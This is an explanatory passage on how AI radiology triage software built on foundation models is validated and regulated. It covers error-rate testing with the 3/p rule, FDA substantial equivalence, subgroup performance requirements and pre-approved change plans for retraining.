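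The software flags scans that may show an urgent problem so that the radiologist reads them sooner, and the radiologist still reads the rest. If the software misses a fracture, the patient waits longer but still gets a diagnosis. Errors therefore have moderate consequences, and an ordinary study is large enough to test for the required error rate. By the 3/*p* rule, if the software missed none of 300 scans with fractures, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent.

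Devices like this usually reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale for the same purpose. The comparison concerns the intended use, so the foundation model itself receives no clearance. For triage software, US rules require performance tests on data with enough cases from the important groups of patients and types of image acquisition. This requirement directly addresses the hospital effects found in pathology models. It only partly addresses the hidden groups that Salaudeen and colleagues found in chest X-rays, because a maker can ensure enough cases only from groups that someone has identified.

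A maker who adds a new condition therefore has to show that the software works for that condition. Success with rib fractures, for example, does not replace a test on internal bleeding. The foundation model may still make each product cheaper to build, since one backbone can serve many heads and each head needs fewer labelled scans.

US rules allow updates more easily. A maker can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan for future changes, including retraining, and the tests each new version must pass. Versions that stay within the plan then need no new application. This could save a lot of work for a company with many products built on one backbone, though it would still have to run the agreed tests for every product whenever the backbone changed.
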